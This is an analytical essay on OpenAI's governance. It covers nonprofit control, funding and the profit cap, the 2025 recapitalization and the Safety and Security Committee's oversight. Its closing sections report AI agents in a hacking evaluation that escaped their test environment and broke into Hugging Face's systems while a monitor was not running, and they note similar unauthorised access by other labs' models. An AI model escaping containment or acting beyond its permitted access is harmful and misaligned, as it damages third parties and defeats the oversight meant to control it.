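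The sworn testimony makes the strongest form of this view harder to defend. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati all testified that Altman had misled people. Some of them had quarrelled with him, and Sutskever and Murati now run competing companies, but a misunderstanding would not usually lead four people to testify this way. Murati, however, believed both that Altman was sometimes deceptive and that he should stay, so a person could accept all of their evidence and still think the dismissal was unwise.

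These explanations can all be partly true, and one case isn't enough to tell how much each contributed. Separating the effect of the staff's financial stake from that of the board's poor preparation would require a case where a well-prepared board dismissed a chief executive whose staff had just as much to lose. The same revolt could also have happened at an investor-owned company with a popular chief executive and a rival offering everyone jobs. The case does show that the power to appoint and remove the people in charge isn't enough to give a charity control of an AI developer.

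In *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner and McCauley concluded from their experience that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and they called on governments to regulate AI. Taylor and Summers replied that they didn't accept the former directors' account of events and pointed to WilmerHale's findings. Toner and McCauley's claim that self-governance is unreliable holds whether the cause was money or poor planning, because the safeguard collapsed the first time the board used it. This matters because they had an obvious reason to blame incentives more than their own preparation. The collapse is much weaker evidence for their claim only if the board was wrong to dismiss Altman.

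Regulation would also have addressed the weakness that Microsoft's offer exposed. If a board holds back a dangerous model, staff can leave and build it at another company, but a law against the model would apply at Microsoft too.

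## Can a charity pay for AGI without giving up control?

Microsoft could offer jobs to nearly all of OpenAI's staff in November 2023 because it already supplied their computing power. The nonprofit had never been able to buy enough of its own. When it applied for tax exemption in 2016, its assets included a $10 million loan from Altman. It planned to train an AI to play many different games and to build a robot that did housework. It also told the tax authorities that it did not plan to form joint ventures with for-profit companies or help develop commercial products, according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance*.

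### What donors and investors paid

Donors had given OpenAI $130.5 million by 2019, but the cost of the computing it needed was rising much faster than donations could. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to a letter OpenAI's lawyers sent to California's attorney general in May 2025.

After the work moved into the capped-profit subsidiary, the nonprofit became tiny. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions. The OpenAI Foundation's tax return shows that its net assets fell from $21.1 million to $14.0 million that year. Investors valued the business it controlled at $157 billion.

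Those investors had begun to attach conditions to their money. The $6.6 billion they invested in October 2024 would turn into debt if OpenAI didn't become a conventional for-profit business within two years, according to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. A borrower has to repay debt with interest even when it is losing money, and OpenAI lost about $5 billion that year.

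In March 2025, OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round, three quarters of it from the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank. OpenAI stood to lose up to $10 billion of this if it did not restructure by the end of the year, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI closes $40 billion funding round, largest private tech deal on record*, or $20 billion according to Chan Loui.

Investments in OpenAI grew again after the restructuring. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months later, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. In March 2026, investors committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion.

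OpenAI still spends about twice what it earns. In the third quarter of 2026, it reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That loss excludes $2.6 billion that it paid employees in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. At this rate, everything the early donors gave would last a little over a day. A charity that wants to build AGI therefore has to use investors' money, and the dispute is about what investors can demand in return.

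### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation and give the nonprofit a minority stake. The nonprofit would lose control of the business and make grants in health care, education and science. OpenAI said that, at the scale of funding it sought, investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

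OpenAI's lawyers made the argument more fully in the letter of May 2025, although by then OpenAI had dropped the plan and they were defending a version in which the nonprofit stayed in control. They wrote that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion. They also said that many potential investors had declined to join OpenAI's recent funding rounds because its structure didn't offer them traditional, easy-to-understand equity, and that employees had the same complaint. They argued that if OpenAI fell behind for lack of money and staff, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI, so raising capital served the mission.

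This is a good argument for simpler shares, but a weak one for ending the charity's control. A company can sell investors ordinary shares while someone else appoints its directors, and the lawyers themselves promised in their letter both "a recognizable capital structure" and continued nonprofit control. The claim about reluctant investors is also hard to assess, because OpenAI gave no names or amounts, and an investor who declined may have disliked the cap on profits, the nonprofit's control or the price.

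The critics thought that no stake or grant budget could replace the control the nonprofit was giving up. Chan Loui argued that the nonprofit's purpose was tied "uniquely and very specifically" to control of the business, because its main activity was overseeing how OpenAI developed AGI. As a grantmaker, it could do a great deal of good but would have no say in that development.

### Why cy pres stood in the way

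A charity generally needs a court's approval to change the purpose of assets it already holds, under a doctrine called cy pres (from old French for "as near as possible"). The attorney general takes part in the case. The court first asks whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. If so, it asks whether the new purpose is close enough to the old one. For example, a fund for treating a disease that no longer exists might be used to treat a related disease, but not to build a sports ground.

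Chan Loui and the law professor Jill Horwitz applied this test in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025). Ensuring that AGI benefits humanity was still lawful and possible. It was not wasteful either, because a purpose becomes wasteful when a charity has more assets than it needs, and OpenAI said it had too few. The remaining ground was that the purpose had become "impracticable", a vague term that courts rarely apply. Chan Loui and Horwitz doubted that a court would accept investors' dislike of the structure as a reason, because the nonprofit's purpose was to protect humanity, not to win the race to AGI. They also thought that grants for health care and education were too far from the original purpose to pass the second part of the test.

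As Chan Loui understood it, OpenAI's position was that cy pres didn't apply because the nonprofit would still be benefiting humanity, only through different activities. She found this plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but not for OpenAI's nonprofit.

The wording of the purpose partly supports both sides. The certificate of incorporation commits the nonprofit to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including by conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research". It doesn't mention controlling a company, and for its first three years the nonprofit had no for-profit subsidiary to control. So control is better understood as a means to the purpose than as the purpose itself. But the December plan offered no substitute for control, since a grant to a hospital doesn't change how anyone builds AGI.

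A revised plan might have done better. Chan Loui and Horwitz themselves accepted that the nonprofit could stop being the parent company if it received fair market value, including compensation for losing control, and if most of its directors had no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners. Its new work would include monitoring and reporting on AI companies.

Whether the old purpose was impracticable depends largely on how close to the cutting edge the charity needed to be. Chan Loui cited AI experts who believed that OpenAI could pursue AGI at a slower, more thoughtful pace. If so, it could manage with less capital. If a developer has to be at the cutting edge to have any influence, as OpenAI's Charter assumes, a shortage of capital is a much bigger obstacle. Even then, OpenAI would have had to show that it could not raise the money without ending the nonprofit's control. No court considered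 the question, because OpenAI withdrew the plan on May 5, 2025.

### What is control worth?

Even a charity free to sell control would have trouble setting a price. In February 2025, Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a competitor's sham and said it would be irrelevant anyway because control wasn't changing hands.

A buyer pays for what he can do with the business and has no reason to pay for the harm to strangers that the charity would have prevented. Suppose, with invented figures, that a disaster would cost the world $100 trillion and that the charity's control makes it one percentage point less likely. Control is then worth $1 trillion to the public, about ten times Musk's bid. The charity should sell only if it could use the money to reduce the danger by at least as much, for example by paying for independent tests of every company's models.

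That figure assumes that the charity can enforce its decisions, which the events of November 2023 give reason to doubt. If the board had only a one-in-ten chance of enforcing them, control would be worth $100 billion to the public, and Musk's bid would look nearly fair. Critics can't easily argue both that the board's control had proved worthless and that no sum could make up for losing it. They could argue that a better board would use that control better, and that a charity that sells control probably can't buy it back if AGI turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

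### Votes without capital

After OpenAI's reversal, Horwitz asked how the nonprofit would keep control and whether that control would last. In Engadget's report, Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor, described several ways to keep it. The simplest is to give the nonprofit most of the ordinary shares, with one vote each. But if it held 51 of 100 shares and the company sold 20 new ones to investors, it would have only 42.5 percent of the votes. A growing AI company repeatedly sells new shares, so the nonprofit would soon lose its majority.

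A more stable method is to create a special class of stock and state in the company's charter that only holders of that stock may elect a majority of the board. The company can then issue any number of ordinary shares without affecting that right. Under the final terms of October 2025, the Foundation holds such stock, called Class N, alongside its 26 percent equity stake. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell that entire stake and still control the board.

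Anthropic has separated votes from money even more sharply. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors and has no economic rights. Under the original plan, the trust would at first elect one of five directors and gain a majority only with time or after the company reached certain milestones (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold the single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. Members of the public can buy only Class A shares, and the company warns that these buyers generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote" (quoted in Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

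### Do investors accept it?

Investors bought the Class A shares anyway. In November 2026, Anthropic priced them at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78, and sold about 980 million rather than the planned 825 million (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). It raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)).

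Weak voting rights are common in new listings. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41 percent of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Founders of the most promising companies can probably insist on keeping control because investors want the shares so badly, so this difference doesn't show that taking votes away from shareholders raises returns.

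Founder control is also a poor comparison for control by a charity. Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price, so investors can expect them to care about profit. Investors have much more reason to fear control by a charity, because its directors may have a duty to turn down profit.

Anthropic's trust is therefore better evidence than its founders' share, because Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as insulated from any financial interest in the company. OpenAI is even better evidence, because a charity appoints its whole board, and investors committed the $122 billion five months after the restructuring confirmed the charity's right to do so.

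OpenAI has since found it harder to raise money. In autumn 2026 it sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had raised $15 billion by mid-November. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes the change to worries about spending on data centres and to the result of the US midterm elections. Investors were also lowering their estimates of Anthropic's value at the time, so the charity's control doesn't seem to have been the main reason for OpenAI's difficulty.

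Investors may also be willing to invest because they don't expect the Foundation to use its power. If they see a 5 percent chance that it will block a product and halve the company's value, they should pay 2.5 percent less for the company's shares. At a 50 percent chance, they should pay 25 percent less. A small discount may therefore mean that investors tolerate strict oversight, but it may also mean that they expect the Foundation to be lenient.

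Even the larger discount wouldn't necessarily cause the charity to lose control. In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before adding their own money, so their $122 billion bought about 14 percent of the company. If they had valued it a quarter lower, the same sum would have bought about 18 percent. That would be expensive for the existing owners, but it wouldn't weaken the special shares. But if investors were nearly certain that the charity would block the most valuable products, they might refuse to invest on any terms.

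### What the charity gave up with the profit cap

The nonprofit kept control in May 2025, but OpenAI still abolished the cap on investors' profits, as the December plan had proposed. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when there might be one dominant AGI effort, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". The nonprofit exchanged its right to everything above the cap for ordinary equity.

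As a simplified example, suppose that the claims of all investors and employees are capped at a total of $1 trillion, and that the nonprofit receives whatever the company is worth above that. If the company is worth V trillion dollars, the nonprofit gets V − 1 trillion under the cap and 0.26 × V trillion with a 26 percent stake. The cap gives the nonprofit more when V is above 1/0.74, or about 1.35.

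| Value of the company | Nonprofit's remainder under the cap | Value of a 26 percent stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $0.78 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The real terms were more complicated. The caps differed between rounds and applied to payments over many years. The nonprofit also held a capped stake, and each new round added claims to be paid before the remainder. A 26 percent stake also shrinks as the company issues new shares.

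At OpenAI's November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake is still worth slightly more than the remainder would be. The exchange looks bad only if OpenAI becomes far more valuable, which its founders expected to happen with AGI. Under the cap, most of that wealth would have gone to a charity for all of humanity.

The remainder can be worth more than the 26 percent stake even if such success is unlikely. Suppose the company will end up worth either $1 trillion or $10 trillion. The remainder is worth more on average as long as the chance of $10 trillion is above about 4 percent. If that chance is 10 percent, the remainder is worth $0.9 trillion on average and the stake about $0.49 trillion.

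OpenAI would answer that the company could never reach $10 trillion with the cap in place because it couldn't raise the money, and this could be right. If the cap had cut the chance of reaching $10 trillion from 10 percent to 5 percent, the remainder would be worth $0.45 trillion on average, a little less than the stake. So whether the charity made a good bargain depends on how much capital the cap was driving away, and OpenAI hasn't published figures that would show this.

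The cap also gave a charity that was supposed to be careful a financial reason to take risks. Suppose the board can choose a cautious plan that makes the company worth $1 trillion for certain, or a gamble with equal chances of $2 trillion and nothing. With a 26 percent stake, the nonprofit gets $0.26 trillion on average either way. If investors' gains are instead capped at $1 trillion and the nonprofit gets the rest, it gets nothing from the cautious plan and an average of $0.5 trillion from the gamble. A nonprofit that thought only about its future wealth would therefore choose the gamble, while investors would prefer the cautious plan.

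### A charity with one very large investment

The Foundation's ordinary shares give it a milder form of the same problem. It reported assets of $167 billion at the end of 2025, nearly all of them OpenAI stock and rights to more. If it still had 26 percent of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, its stake would be worth $325 billion. A safety delay that lowered OpenAI's value by a tenth would then cost the Foundation $32.5 billion, more than the $25 billion it has promised to spend on health research and other causes.

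This conflict can affect even unselfish directors. A director who owns no OpenAI shares may still vote for a risky release because a higher share price would pay for research that saves lives. Rules against personal financial interests don't prevent this, since she gains nothing herself. A stock-market listing could increase the pressure, because directors would see every day how much money their caution was costing. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but said it might take a while, because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), in *OpenAI files for IPO*). According to Mint, OpenAI now intends to go public in 2027.

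The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that charities have raised doubts about the Foundation's independence from the company. The Foundation could become less dependent by selling shares, which wouldn't affect its right to appoint the board. But selling even a fifth of a $325 billion stake would mean raising $65 billion from investors, and OpenAI itself had trouble raising $20 billion. The Foundation would compete with OpenAI for the same money, although a stock market listing would bring in more buyers.

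Another remedy is to give the votes and the wealth to different bodies. Anthropic has partly done this. Its trust holds the Class T share, which can't earn anything, while its Public Benefit Fund holds nonvoting stock amounting to about 5 percent of the company. Trustees in this position have no grant budget to protect when they consider a delay. But a controller needs some money of its own, or it will depend on the company for lawyers and technical experts. OpenAI's nonprofit, with $14 million, was close to being that dependent in 2024. A charity could meet those costs from a much smaller fund invested outside the company.

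### How capital can weaken control without votes

OpenAI's record since 2025 is good evidence that a charity can raise enough capital without giving up control. The Foundation appoints the company's board, yet investors have supplied more money than they did under the profit cap. Some may have preferred a different structure, but they didn't insist on it.

The investors of 2024 could not appoint directors, but they had other ways to influence the company. The prospect of $6.6 billion turning into debt gave the board a strong reason to change the structure these investors disliked. Investors can also pay in stages, so a board that needs the next payment has to consider how they will react to its decisions. Amazon promised $50 billion in the March 2026 round, but $35 billion of it depends on future conditions, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*.

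Long-term contracts restrict a board too. Business Today's *OpenAI IPO strategy to include retail investors, says CFO Sarah Friar* reports that OpenAI plans to spend more than $600 billion on cloud computing over five years. Friar also wants the company to rely more on borrowing, because "raising equity forever doesn't make any sense". Lenders don't vote for directors or dilute anyone's shares, but they expect repayment on schedule even if the board holds back the product meant to earn the money. Anthropic has the same difficulty on a larger scale, with about $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly $70 billion of it due within a year.

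If OpenAI uses cash at roughly the rate of its operating loss, the $15 billion it had raised by mid-November would last about four months. A board that halted an important model might soon have to ask for more money from the investors it had just disappointed. The board would still have legal control, but using it could make money harder to raise.

A charity could prepare for a safety pause by negotiating the right to suspend its computing purchases during one and by keeping enough cash to outlast it. A year of losses at the third-quarter 2026 rate would total about $44 billion. Investors would want a higher return on money that sits idle, but in March 2026 they committed nearly three times that $44 billion without gaining the right to appoint any directors.

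## What control did OpenAI's nonprofit keep in 2025, and how has it been used?

Two agreements from October 2025 reserve the right to appoint OpenAI's directors for the OpenAI Foundation, so investors can't appoint them. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with the nonprofit on October 27, and Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, issued a matching statement the next day. Her office had reviewed the recapitalization for more than a year and hired outside lawyers and its own financial adviser to help, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

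Both officials agreed only not to object to the restructuring, and Bonta made this conditional on OpenAI having given him all the important facts. If OpenAI left any out, he could probably reopen the matter. The memorandum lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it, and disputes about it go to a court in San Francisco.

### The powers the Foundation kept

The Foundation's control comes from its Class N stock. While it holds these shares, its board alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and can remove them. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

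- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change the mission in its certificate of incorporation
- sell the company or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares
- amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N stock

The list protects the company's structure. It doesn't mention releasing a model, signing a contract with the Pentagon or borrowing $50 billion. OpenAI Group's board can decide these matters without asking the Foundation, unless a decision raises a question of safety or security.

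On those questions, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The mission is for AGI to benefit everyone, so a director could weigh the patients whom an early release would help against the dangers, but she couldn't count a higher share price as a reason to release it.

A lot therefore depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, which the memorandum doesn't define. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by critics of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI hasn't published its own interpretation either. If OpenAI Group wanted to halve a team that tests models for dangerous abilities, its directors could consider shareholders' returns if they treated this as a budget decision, but not if they treated it as a safety decision. The directors would initially decide how to classify it.

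The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group is supposed to give the committee an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. Neither this contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority is public.

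The committee's chair cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board, but may attend all its meetings and receives the information that directors regularly receive. The agreements kept Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, as chair. They don't bar the committee's other members from OpenAI Group's board.

The Foundation can also require OpenAI Group to provide, free of charge, the staff, research, models and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, the directors could ask for fifty engineers to inspect the company's test environments, and OpenAI Group would have to convince those same directors that the request was unreasonable.

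The attorneys general have a right to information. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and some of the Foundation's directors twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in who controls OpenAI Group, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the rights of Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta's office can hire experts to study such a proposal at OpenAI's expense, but it can't veto the proposal. If Bonta objected, he would have to go to court.

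The memorandum also lets the Foundation's board decide when, "if ever", to give up its Class N stock. So the agreements protect the charity's control from investors but not from its own directors. The directors would find it very hard to defend in court giving control away for nothing, but easier to defend exchanging it for a large sum or a promise of better safety research.

### What the nonprofit lost

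The outcome was much better for the nonprofit than OpenAI's abandoned plan of December 2024, which would have ended its control altogether. It was worse than what the nonprofit had before. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the critics compared the old and new structures, and the main differences are these:

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
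| Where the mission comes before profit | In all decisions | In safety and security decisions |
| Who manages the business | The nonprofit | OpenAI Group's board, which the Foundation appoints |
| Who can remove the people in charge | The nonprofit's board | The Foundation's board, or two thirds of shareholders' votes |
| Who governs AGI once it exists | The nonprofit | OpenAI Group, subject to the SSC |
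| The nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2 percent, plus everything above investors' caps | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold |

The first row probably affects the most decisions. Prices, lobbying, advertising and the choice of customers can influence whether AGI benefits humanity, but when deciding on these, OpenAI Group's directors now only have to balance the mission against other interests. The critics particularly regretted that the rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, since a company can make the world less safe by fighting a good law as well as by releasing an unsafe model.

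The nonprofit's loss of special rights over AGI matters more in the long run. When the nonprofit could have kept an AGI system off the market, Microsoft's rights excluded AGI technologies. They no longer do. The critics accept that nonprofit governance of AGI might have been incompatible with OpenAI's plans to list its shares.

Shareholders' new power to remove directors is limited. Removal takes two thirds of the vote, and shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of OpenAI Group's board in any twelve months. The Foundation would also choose the replacements. If it voted its 26 percent against a removal, the others would need about 90 percent of the remaining shares to reach two thirds of the total (66.7 ÷ 74). The Foundation would lose some of this protection if it sold shares to pay for grants. With no ordinary shares left, it would still appoint the board,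 but holders of two thirds of the shares could remove its choices, a few at a time.

The Foundation's right to more shares, called a warrant, could affect its judgement. The warrant takes effect only if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A 26 percent stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, so the threshold is about $5 trillion, or more if OpenAI issues new shares. If the extra shares were worth $300 billion at that point (an invented figure), a safety pause that cut the chance of reaching the threshold by ten percentage points would cost the Foundation $30 billion on average, on top of any fall in the value of its existing stake. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this incentive could bias the SSC towards speed, although the rule on safety decisions forbids the committee to consider it.

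Another complaint, that OpenAI removed safety from its mission, is partly mistaken. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* reports that the tax form covering 2023 described an aim to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", and that the form covering 2024 dropped "safely". But the tax form only describes the mission. The certificate of incorporation defines it, and the memorandum kept the certificate's wording. In October 2025, Jennings's office still described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. The form's new wording may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it doesn't change the directors' legal duty.

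The new arrangement may provide stronger oversight in practice than the old one. Before 2025, the nonprofit's board could in theory overrule the business on anything, but it couldn't keep Altman out after dismissing him. The attorneys general had general powers over the charity, but no list of promises to check and no regular meetings. Not For Private Gain concedes that the attorneys general may now oversee OpenAI more closely in practice, even though they have less to oversee.

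### Nine directors on two boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director who did not. The agreements required a second such director within a year, and on September 9 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a specialist in AI safety.

*OpenAI Report Card*, the critics' October 2026 review, calls the appointment the "bare minimum" and suggests it may have been a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. The complaint about timing is weak, because OpenAI acted about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano also meets the request Not For Private Gain made in November 2025 for a director with expertise relevant to overseeing safety. The critics' complaint about the numbers is stronger, because Kolter and Christiano have two of eleven votes and need four of the other nine directors to win a majority.

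The overlap weakens some of the Foundation's best rights. Its board makes the final decision in disputes with OpenAI Group over staff and resources, but nine of its members also sit on the Group's board, so they are unlikely to make large demands of the Group.

There is still a case for the two boards sharing some directors. An entirely separate board would know less about the company, and the board of November 2023 suffered from knowing too little. On safety and security, the rules also give a shared director the same duty in both roles, to the mission alone. The conflict is sharper when OpenAI Group decides how much computing power to buy or when to list its shares, because she must then balance several interests as a director of the company while owing her loyalty to the mission as a director of the Foundation.

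The agreements require these directors to attend yearly training on their two sets of duties. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so the company helps train the directors who oversee it. This may work well enough, but it depends on directors noticing when a business question has become a safety question.

Several directors also have interests in companies that deal with OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo are among the leaders with shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, and OpenAI signed its $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, an energy company that has been in talks to sell OpenAI power. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain adds that David Vélez and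 Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

These interests would reward a director for OpenAI's growth, though not directly for approving an unsafe model. A long pause could reduce orders for chips and power, and a customer may not want to lose a product it relies on. The memorandum requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but lets that board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's judgement. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI easily meets the requirement if "independent" is read narrowly to mean not employed by the company. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, and outsiders can't check whether directors stay out of decisions that affect their own investments.

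The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares. These inquiries may establish whether OpenAI got fair terms, but are less likely to show whether an outside interest ever changed a decision about safety.

### A large charity with a small staff

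The Foundation has the money for serious oversight. At the end of 2025 it held $167 billion in assets, made up of about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to the New York Times report that Slashdot relayed on December 2, 2026. The rights are probably the warrant, whose value OpenAI had not previously disclosed.

The nonprofit has also begun to give away much more money. Its grants rose from $7.6 million in 2024 to about $41 million in 2025, which went to more than 200 organisations. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved grants of that amount over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

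Not For Private Gain considers this slow. US law requires private foundations, which usually get their money from one donor, to distribute about 5 percent of their assets a year. The OpenAI Foundation isn't a private foundation, so the rule doesn't apply, but 5 percent of its $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. The critics think a charity whose leaders expect AGI soon should spend faster. However, the Foundation holds shares rather than cash. It also had almost no staff until March 2026, so spending $8 billion in its first year would probably have led to many bad grants.

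The critics also noted that in June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to support it with company money. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have contributed its own money, the Foundation's contribution saved the company money and added little for the public.

Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists the Foundation's senior appointments of March 2026, which included heads for life sciences, AI resilience and civil society, a finance chief and a director of operations. None of these jobs is to monitor OpenAI Group. By September, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to monitoring it, and the Foundation still had no chief executive.

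Taylor described the Foundation in similar terms at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Asked whether it had staff working on AI safety research, he answered that OpenAI Group "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". That is a fair description of whom the Foundation employs but a poor one of its legal role, because the agreements have its committee oversee OpenAI Group's safety work.

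The SSC's part-time directors may have help with their work even though the Foundation has no employees. OpenAI Group could be lending them researchers under the agreement on staff and resources, which isn't public. But those researchers would return to the managers whose work they had been checking, which would give them a reason to be lenient.

### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony at the trial in May 2026. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions the committee's requests for information before its final review had ended up delaying a model. He added that nobody had pushed back.

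The SSC has achieved more than the 2023 board did. It asked for delays and got them, whereas the board's one large intervention failed within five days. The informal delays are also a good sign, because a committee that only wanted to look careful could approve each model on the day its papers arrived.

However, the public doesn't know which models Kolter meant or how long they were delayed. The SSC has had its authority since September 2024, so one or both delays may have come before the 2025 agreements. It is also unclear why managers didn't push back. They may accept the committee's authority, or the delays may have been too short to argue over. A company loses little by waiting ten days for more tests, but it would lose a great deal if the committee kept its best model off the market for six months while a competitor released a similar one. Nothing Kolter described seems to have tested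 the committee's authority in that way.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI called this the most serious unwanted behaviour it had found in its models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). By the end of September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

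The incident tested the SSC's oversight of how OpenAI develops models, which gets less attention than its oversight of releases. One of the models involved wasn't on the market, so halting its release would have prevented nothing. But the committee's authority to require safety measures is broad enough that it could probably have stopped the tests if it had known that something was wrong.

Some OpenAI employees did know part of it. According to Not For Private Gain, a team noticed in May that agents were communicating in unintended ways, but didn't understand the significance. In late June, staff investigating suspicious activity advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7 after fixing a server the agents had crashed, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible, and did so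 only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about any of this beforehand. Either the directors knew and misjudged the danger by letting the tests continue, or the arrangements for informing them were inadequate. The chair has a right only to the information that OpenAI Group's board receives, so he need not be told about a problem that the board never hears about. No company can report every server crash to a committee of directors, and the early signs may have looked trivial at the time. A useful account would cover what sort of event OpenAI's staff had to report to the committee, and whether that included the events of May and June.

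Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may count in safety decisions. "Potentially" is important because the rule governs directors' reasons, and a careful board with no interest in profit can still oversee a badly designed test. A stronger case would need evidence such as minutes or messages showing that OpenAI resumed the tests to meet a launch date.

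OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out the company's findings and its plans for better security and monitoring. OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its main monitoring systems wasn't running on those evaluations. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri has since said that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The critics partly accept this, because models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but they consider OpenAI's case arguably the worst.

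That comparison is uncomfortable for supporters of charity control, because Meta belongs to ordinary shareholders, has no charity above it, and had the same general type of failure as OpenAI. One incident at each company can't show which structure is safer, but nothing in the events of July suggests that the Foundation's oversight made OpenAI's testing more careful than its competitors'.

OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee its investigation. Infobae reports that OpenAI was examining about 50 petabytes of data from training and evaluation, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and that this could take months. A few part-time directors can ask good questions about a review of that size, but they can't repeat it, so they have to trust the investigators.

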